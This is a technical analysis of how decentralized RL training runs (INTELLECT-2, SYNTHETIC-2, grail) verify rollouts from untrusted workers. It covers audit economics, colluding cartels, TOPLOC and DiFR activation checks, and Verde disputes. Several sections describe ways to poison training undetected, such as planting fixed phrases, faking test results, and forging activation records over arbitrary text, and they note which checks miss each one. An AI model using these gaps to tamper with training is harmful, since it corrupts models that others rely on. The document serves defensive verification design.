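The finding agrees with earlier work by Yurkewych, Levine and Rosenberg (2005), who treated the problem as a version of the game between taxpayers and auditors. According to Silaghi and colleagues, Yurkewych and colleagues concluded that redundancy can replace auditing when workers can't collude, because a lone cheat's made-up answer won't match anyone else's and so earns nothing. When workers can collude, redundancy loses this protection, and sending each task to one worker is cheaper, provided the buyer always audits some results and can impose heavy penalties. Yurkewych and colleagues also assumed that workers act for profit.

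Several assumptions behind these results fit a training run badly:

- **The check is cheap.** Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that verifying an answer takes less work than producing it. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, point out that for many outsourced tasks it takes as much.
- **Each lie costs a separate penalty.** Suppose a worker loses a deposit of 10 only once, however many of its results are false, and loses payment only for those the trainer checked. With 24 tasks per step and an 8.9% check rate, a worker that fakes all of them expects to earn about 17, compared with 4.8 for honest work. The deposit would have to be about 24 to remove that advantage.
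- **Nobody makes honest mistakes.** At the lowest rate that deters a lone worker, an honest worker whose results fail a fraction *e* of checks loses *e* × *C* per task on average. If rounding makes 5% of its checks fail, it loses a quarter of its profit of 0.2 per task.

The trainer can check less often if it uses the same workers repeatedly. *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015) describes a design in which the trainer announces after each task how many different answers it received. If there was more than one, all the workers cheat in later rounds, which hurts whoever cheated first. Fines grow with the number of workers caught cheating. With three workers and the figures above, a check rate between 4.7% and 6.8% would keep everyone honest, compared with 18% for a single round with a fixed penalty. But one honest rounding difference would also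 produce two answers and cause all the workers to start cheating. The analysis excludes unintentional errors and malicious workers, and a run on mixed consumer hardware would have at least the errors.

### Saboteurs who accept the fine

The inequality compares two profits, so it doesn't show whether lying loses money. At the 8.9% check rate, a worker who lies on every task still earns 0.2 per task, the same as an honest one, so someone who wants to damage the model could attack it without losing money.

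A lie loses money on average only if the check rate exceeds *S* / (*S* + *P*), which is 10.7% in the example. Even at 20%, a lie costs the saboteur only about 1.04, roughly the cost of generating one rollout. Putting a fixed phrase into 400 rollouts would therefore cost about as much as generating 400 honest ones, which a competitor or prankster could easily afford. At a penalty of 100, the same 400 lies would cost as much as generating 7,600 rollouts. A trainer worried about sabotage should therefore base its deposits on the damage a false rollout can do, rather than on the cost of generating one. Larger deposits keep out honest people with little money, but they also make Sybil identities more expensive, since each new account needs its own deposit.

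Christoforou and colleagues handle malicious workers by choosing the most reputable workers for each task and lowering the reputation of anyone caught in a check. In one version, a caught worker's reputation can never recover. They prove that with some mixtures of workers, only checking every time can guarantee correct results, because malicious workers who outnumber the places on a task may fill all of them. The malicious workers in their model lie in every round, which makes them easy to catch. A cartel that lies only on captured tasks would pass nearly all of its checks and keep its high reputation.

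### Paying someone to expose the cartel

A trainer can offer part of the cartel's forfeited deposits to anyone who exposes it. Accusations are easy to test because the trainer only has to recompute the disputed rollout.

Cartel members with different owners have some reason to betray each other. If two accounts have agreed to return the same false rollout, one of them could instead generate the honest rollout, report its partner and collect half of the partner's deposit of 10. It would earn 5.2 on the task, compared with 1.2 for keeping quiet. But in the cartel with a tenth of the workers, each member gets about 4.6 captured tasks per step and saves the cost of a rollout on each, so one betrayal would earn less than one more step of cheating. With deposits of 100, a betrayal would earn more than ten steps of cheating.

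The offer doesn't tempt a single owner of many accounts, who would only be paying himself. If the reward were larger than the deposit, he could even profit by having one account lie and another report it. The reward should therefore always be smaller than what the accused account forfeits.

An outvoted honest worker is a more reliable informant because it has the correct rollout, isn't part of the cartel, and has just lost its payment. The trainer could let any worker that loses a vote pay a fee for a recomputation, and return the fee with a share of the winners' deposits if the appeal succeeds. The fee discourages workers from appealing when they know they are wrong. Appeals work against Sybil identities and saboteurs as well as profit-seeking groups, but only when at least one honest worker received the task.

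### Looking for cartels in the voting record

The record of past votes contains traces of a cartel even though each vote looks normal. Silaghi and colleagues proposed a way to find them, designed for volunteer projects, where fines are impossible:

1. The server sends every task to three workers and waits for all three results, even if the first two agree.
2. After many tasks, a statistical model picks out workers whose lost votes fit the pattern of a machine that makes mistakes on its own.
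3. The server looks at the remaining disputes. If a worker that seems reliable lost to two others, it suspects the two winners.
4. It sends those tasks to more workers before accepting a result.

The simulated saboteurs could contact each other at any time. The method was effective when most workers were honest, and it assumed that the saboteurs didn't know about it.

Counting lost votes would be enough to identify a cartel that lies at every opportunity. In the example with 512 workers, an honest worker would have lost about five votes after 20 steps, or a little over seven hours at INTELLECT-2's pace. All 51 members of the cartel would have lost none, but so would only about four of the 461 honest workers. By then, though, about 2,300 false rollouts would have gone into training.

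A cartel that knew the trainer was tracking votes could have its members lose a few on purpose. Rounding would also blur the record. If it made every worker lose one vote per step, the cartel's lies would raise an honest worker's losses by only about a quarter. With two replicas per task, the cartel would never be in a dispute, so the record would contain no evidence against it. Recomputing a disputed rollout immediately shows who lied, so a trainer would mainly use voting patterns to choose which disputes to recompute when there are too many to check them all.

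### When cheats outnumber honest workers

Voting can't protect against colluders who control most of the workers. If they control 60%, they hold at least two of a task's three replicas 65% of the time. Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues show in *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) that a computation can still succeed when a malicious adversary controls any share of the workers below 100%, provided honest workers can check an answer with little computation. They assume the adversary knows everything about the system's past and present but can't predict which workers the supervisor will pick next.

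One scheme assigns workers to a task one after another. Each new worker checks the answers that earlier workers produced. If one is correct, the new worker adopts it instead of doing the task. Otherwise it does the task itself. One honest worker is therefore enough, and later honest workers will recognize its answer however many false ones there are. If half of the workers are malicious, the chance that ten in a row are all malicious is about 0.1%. If 90% are malicious, it takes 66 workers to bring the chance that low. The number of honest workers who compute each task stays close to one, because the others only check.

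Earlier schemes in which workers check each other tolerated far fewer cheaters. Augustine and colleagues mention one by Goodrich that finds every false answer with six copies of each task if at most 5% of participants are malicious.

Rollouts only partly meet the condition that answers take little compute to check. Grading takes little compute but doesn't show where the text came from. Replaying the text through the policy does show this, but it takes a third to a fifth as long as generating the text, whereas the scheme treats the compute for checking as negligible. If five of ten workers are honest, one generates the rollout and the other four replay at least one text each, which adds 0.8 to 1.3 times the compute of generating it. Rounds also have to be long enough for a worker to generate a rollout. If each round takes ten minutes, ten rounds take 100 minutes, as long as four to five of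 INTELLECT-2's training steps. A trusted trainer could replay the text itself as soon as the first worker returned it, without waiting for the other nine.

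## Checking one copy instead of comparing several

INTELLECT-2 and the grail network both generate each rollout once. The worker sends the text with a small record of the model's internal calculations. A validator with its own copy of the policy then checks the record by prefill replay, which runs the finished text through the model in a single pass. This takes a fraction of the compute of a second rollout and tolerates rounding differences, so workers don't need reproducible software. Workers could also use prefill replay to check each other.

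In principle, a worker could attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right program, but current methods are too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 986 seconds to prove each token from a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to check it. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 19 to check.

### How TOPLOC works

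TOPLOC is the method that Prime Intellect developed and used in INTELLECT-2. It relies on the final hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes for each token just before it scores the possible next ones. An 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 of them per token. Changing the weights, the precision or the prompt changes these numbers, but sending them all would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC needs 258 bytes:

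1. For every 32 tokens it generates, the worker finds the 128 largest values in the hidden states and notes their positions.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and sends the polynomial's coefficients with the rollout.
3. The validator feeds the finished text through its own copy of the policy and finds the 128 largest values itself.
4. It puts their positions into the worker's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.
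5. It rejects the rollout if the two sets differ by more than fixed thresholds.

The polynomial saves space because the worker doesn't have to send the positions. Suppose the worker had only two values to report, 10 at position 3 and 16 at position 5. Both points lie on the line 3*x* + 1, so the worker can send 3 and 1 instead of two positions and two values. A validator that also finds its largest values at positions 3 and 5 gets back 10 and 16. If it used a different model and found its largest values at positions 4 and 9, it would get 13 and 28, which probably wouldn't match its own values. With 128 points, the worker sends 128 coefficients of two bytes each, plus two bytes for the modulus. The calculation uses whole numbers and remainders, so the polynomial adds no rounding errors.

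TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A computer stores a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. Ong and colleagues compared the worker's and validator's exponents at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

The validator therefore counts the exponents that differ, and where they agree it measures how far apart the digits are. For 16-bit models it allows 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Ong and colleagues measured how close honest and altered runs came to that limit:

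| Difference between worker and validator | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics cards (A100, one or two RTX 4090s) | At most 20 |
| Attention software | At most 28 |
| Worker added an instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Worker used another model | At least 125 |

In training, a worker could alter the prompt to include the solution and get a short, correct answer. A validator that replays the answer with the official prompt would get different hidden states than the worker did.

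Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues, who developed TOPLOC, found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit weights, and suggest that the check may separate them reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software. Jaghouar and colleagues describe TOPLOC as reliably detecting quantized models, while *DiFR* reports that a single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantization. For 8-bit weights, the narrow margin gives reason to believe *DiFR*'s account.

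*DiFR* also proposes a more sensitive record, Activation-DiFR. The worker multiplies its hidden state by a fixed table of random numbers to condense it into a much shorter list. Small changes in the state produce small changes in the list, so the validator can measure the distance between its own list and the worker's. In the paper's tests, this separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly after two tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed about 300.

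### INTELLECT-2's other checks

A worker can pass TOPLOC with text that it cut short or wrote with another model, so INTELLECT-2's validators also looked at the tokens.

A rollout had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the policy gave a probability above 0.1. This stops a worker from inserting an end marker wherever it likes, but it can still end at the first place where the probability passes 0.1, even if the random draw would have continued the answer. An honest worker who drew an end marker with a probability of 0.05 would fail the check.

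The validator computed the probability that the policy assigned to each token the worker had chosen. When the policy itself generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, with fewer and fewer at lower values towards 0. If a smaller model generated the text, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens that the policy would hardly ever choose.

**Rewards and format.** Besides checking the reward bounds and the assigned problems, the validator made sure that the training software could load the file.

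Workers didn't know which of their rollouts the validator would replay, so the threat of a fine and removal gave them a reason to do every rollout honestly.

None of these checks stops a worker from submitting answers that are much too long. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences that blocked up to 100% of planted-text attacks. Neither worked against overlong answers, because honest answers can be long too. They see no remedy except a length limit for each type of task.

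### What the checks cost

Creating the TOPLOC record slowed INTELLECT-2's generation by only about 1%. The software recorded hidden states during generation and did the remaining work on the CPU while the GPU continued generating.

Replay takes more compute, and estimates of how much vary. *DiFR* puts prefill at three to five times the speed of generation, and Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC's validator can be up to 100 times faster. Generation is slower because the card has to move the model's weights from its main memory to its processor for every token, and it spends much of its time waiting. In a replay, all the tokens are already known, so the card can process many of them each time it loads the weights. Replay's speed advantage should be smaller over workers that generate many answers in one batch, since those answers share the loading.

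The largest measurement comes from SYNTHETIC-2, which collected four million reasoning samples from volunteers' machines in the summer of 2025. Its workers did the same job as rollout workers, though the project produced a dataset and didn't train a policy. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), the median check took 25 times less compute than generating the text again, averaged over the models involved. The project used over 1,250 graphics cards, from RTX 3090s to H200s.

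The project penalized workers 37 times, and Prime Intellect counts all 37 penalties as false positives. That is 0.000925% of four million samples. At this rate, a trainer that checked all 4,096 rollouts in an INTELLECT-2 batch would wrongly reject one about every 26 steps. The percentage assumes that validators checked every sample. If they had checked a random tenth, the true rate would be ten times higher, but still low. The figure doesn't measure how many cheats got through, and lenient thresholds would miss many cheats while producing few false alarms.

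Checks that take little compute also reduce the need for fines. In the earlier example, a trainer that imposed no penalty had to check 83% of rollouts to make honest work more profitable than cheating. If a check takes a twenty-fifth of the compute of a rollout, checking that many adds only about 3% to the compute used for generation. A trainer could then do without large deposits.

### The grail proof

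The grail network has validators that keep a similar record for every token. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the procedure in their 2026 paper on sending weight updates:

1. For each token, the worker selects the 32 largest dimensions of the hidden state.
2. It rounds them on a logarithmic scale, because a few values in a hidden state are far larger than the rest. Each value then loses a similar proportion of its precision.
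3. It condenses the result into a four-byte sketch, which it sends with the text.
4. The validator recomputes the sketches from the text, with tolerances that adapt to the numerical drift between different kinds of hardware.

The grail record takes four bytes per token, about half of TOPLOC's 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate its security at about 148 bits, meaning that someone guessing at random would need around 2^148 attempts to forge a record. Four bytes hold only 32 bits, so the estimate has to combine several tokens. It also doesn't cover a cheat who runs the correct model over dishonest text, since that requires no guessing.

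Workers on the network are anonymous and don't disclose their hardware. That would rule out BOINC's method of comparing results only within one class of machine, but a tolerant check of single copies doesn't depend on knowing the hardware. In three runs on maths problems and three on programming, 7-billion-parameter models trained on the network improved by about 50 percentage points on held-out problems. A policy can therefore learn from rollouts checked this way, but the runs didn't include deliberate attacks to test the check itself.

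### Text that fits the model

An activation record shows that the policy produces these hidden states when given this text, but not that the policy wrote the text. *DiFR* points out that a worker could write anything, run the correct model over it once, and send a perfect record. The record doesn't show whether the worker computed it during generation or afterwards. Based on SYNTHETIC-2's median, that single pass takes about 4% of the compute of an honest rollout, and grail workers have already tried this.

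INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities catches the crudest attack, in which a much weaker model writes the whole answer. It would probably miss a short planted phrase, because eight tokens make up about 1% of an 812-token answer and honest sampling also picks an improbable token now and then. A worker that generates ten honest answers and submits the one it prefers would also pass, because each answer has normal probabilities.

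When it launched the project, Prime Intellect acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that the first version of TOPLOC couldn't detect speculative decoding or arbitrary text fed through the model. The second version uses reproducible Gumbel noise to fix the random numbers that select each token, as Token-DiFR does.

Seeded sampling closes both gaps, but only if the trainer supplies the seed. A worker that picked its own seed could try ten and report the best result. In July 2025 Prime Intellect said its paper on the sampling proof was still to come, so the published evidence for how well seeded checks work came from other work, such as the *DiFR* experiments.

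### What replay leaves unchecked

Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC has more difficulty detecting slight updates to a model's weights, and a policy one or two steps old differs only slightly from the current one. Miahi and Belilovsky say the grail proof rejects rollouts from outdated checkpoints, but so few weights change at each step that its tolerance would have to be very tight to tell consecutive checkpoints apart.

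**The environment.** Suppose the policy writes a program and asks the environment to run the tests. Three tests fail, but the worker tells the policy that all of them passed, so the policy ends its answer. The validator replays the conversation as the worker recorded it. The hidden states match, and so do the seeded tokens, because the policy would have ended its answer after reading that message.

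Replay can't detect a false reward either. However, all but 26,000 of INTELLECT-2's 285,000 tasks were maths problems, which the trainer could easily have graded itself. The rest were programming problems.

Jaghouar and colleagues used trusted validators, each with the full policy in memory. A network without a trusted party can't simply let anyone validate, since a dishonest validator could approve a friend's rollouts or reject a rival's.

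Replication deals with the second and third problems well because it can repeat the parts of a rollout that take little compute without repeating the compute-heavy text generation. After one worker generates a rollout, others can run its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compare the output with what the policy read. They don't need a graphics card or a copy of the policy. The usual precautions apply, such as fixed software versions and saved web responses, but the commands can't differ between machines because the text has already been generated.

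### Several validators for one rollout

Copies can also address the last problem. The trainer can send one rollout to three validators with different owners and accept the verdict that at least two of them reach. If each check takes a twenty-fifth of the compute used to generate the rollout, three checks add 12% to that compute, compared with 200% for two more copies of the rollout. If each check takes a fifth to a third, the range *DiFR* gives, three checks add 60% to 100%.

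Validators can also skip the work. With only 37 penalties among four million samples, a validator that approved everything would almost never be wrong, much like a BOINC host that reports "not prime" every time. To catch this, the trainer can mix in rollouts with known faults and require each validator to return the sketches or scores it calculated. Random assignment and limits on Sybil identities matter as much for validators as for workers.

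When a model is too large for one machine, it is harder to tell which machine caused a bad output. In SYNTHETIC-2, each machine in a group held part of the model and passed intermediate results along. If the final output passed the check, Prime Intellect treated the whole group as honest. If it failed, validators replayed the group's records one stage at a time, found the first faulty machine and penalized only that one.

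### Verde and the one honest worker

Verde, Gensyn's system for checking machine-learning work, needs only one honest worker, while a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. Like a quorum check, Verde gives the same task to at least two workers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

If two workers start from the same state and end with different results, their results must first differ at some step, and at least one of them computed that step incorrectly. The referee only has to repeat that step.

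Arun and colleagues designed the procedure for training and say that it extends directly to generating text. In training, it has two phases:

1. Each worker sends hashes of its saved states at intervals. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ, and the workers rerun that stretch and save more often. They repeat this until they reach a single training step.
2. Each worker then lists every operation in that step, such as one multiplication of two tables, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.

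The referee's next step depends on how the two workers' results differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's published structure. If they disagree about an input, it requests a short proof that the input belongs to the original weights, or looks up the output of an earlier operation on which both workers agreed. It repeats an operation only when the inputs match and the outputs don't, and repeating that single operation takes about a hundredth of the compute and memory of the full step.

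For a rollout, the pass that produces one token would take the place of a training step. Suppose workers A and B disagree about an 812-token answer and their hashes first differ at token 240. The referee checks only the operations that produced that token. It doesn't need the whole policy in memory, so a blockchain program could in principle act as the referee. Arun and colleagues note that Ethereum's programs have no built-in support for the arithmetic that models use, and they leave this problem to future work.

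Workers need to save enough states to find the disagreement without rerunning everything. If they save 20 states per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training run, and if they save 100, they repeat about 1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, saving 20 states takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage, and saving 100 takes several terabytes.

With three replicas per task, a dispute procedure would force the earlier cartel, which controls a tenth of the workers, to hold all three replicas of a task to succeed. Its successes would fall from about 115 per step to about four. An honest worker who would have lost the vote would win the dispute and keep its deposit.

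The guarantee requires at least one honest worker on each task. If all the workers are dishonest and their results differ, the referee exposes all but one of them and still accepts a false result. If they all return the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want workers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as those renting from the same data centre might. Honest workers' results must also match bit for bit, which Gensyn achieves with its slower RepOps software, and the procedure at least doubles the compute for each task. *SENTINEL* reports that checkpoint-based verification, such as Verde, fails against some attacks on training in which each machine holds only a few layers.

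Verde is less useful to a trainer with its own graphics cards, because the trainer already holds the policy and can replay a disputed rollout in one pass without asking the workers to rerun anything. Verde is most useful when the referee can't run the model.

### Replicas and single copies side by side

The following estimates use INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 to 1 between generation and training. They assume all workers are honest and their results match. The lower figures for replay assume it takes 1/25 as much compute as generation, and the higher figures assume it takes 1/3 as much.

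| Method | Total compute, relative to no checks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two replicas that must match | 1.8 | False results from two colluding workers, or a shared bug |
| Majority of three replicas | 2.6 | The same, if two of the three workers collude or share a bug |
| Two replicas with Verde | 1.8, plus the slowdown from reproducible software | False results if both workers collude |
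| One copy, activation record | 1.04 to 1.28 | Text from elsewhere, the best of several attempts, false environment output and rewards |
| One copy, activation record and seeded sampling | 1.04 to 1.28 | False environment output and rewards |
| One copy, three validators, seeded sampling | 1.11 to 1.83 | The same, and anything that two colluding validators approve |

The single-copy rows leave out the small amount of compute needed to rerun environments and graders, a step that would close the largest remaining gap in single-copy checking. They also assume that the validator replays every rollout. INTELLECT-2 replayed a random selection, which took less compute but let some false rollouts through.

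### Do any open runs use replicated rollouts?

The best-documented open runs on strangers' machines, INTELLECT-2 and those on the grail network, check one copy of each rollout. SYNTHETIC-2 ran some tasks several times with different models to measure their difficulty, but those answers weren't meant to match. Smaller or less documented runs may have replicated rollouts by late 2026.

The developers say more about why they chose their checks than why they didn't use replicas, but their explanations suggest two reasons. The first is the overhead of verification. Prime Intellect says it has to verify the output of thousands of unknown machines with little overhead. In Gensyn's announcement of Verde, Arun and colleagues reject having a trusted party reproduce every task because the overhead "would be untenable". That objection applies to replicas too, although Verde needs a second worker to repeat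 a task before anyone can dispute the result.

The other reason is that honest machines with different hardware can round differently. Ong and colleagues criticize an earlier scheme because it hashes hidden states exactly, so these machines would produce different hashes. They designed TOPLOC to tolerate the differences. Requiring replicas to match token for token would bring the problem back, and solving it would require slower software.
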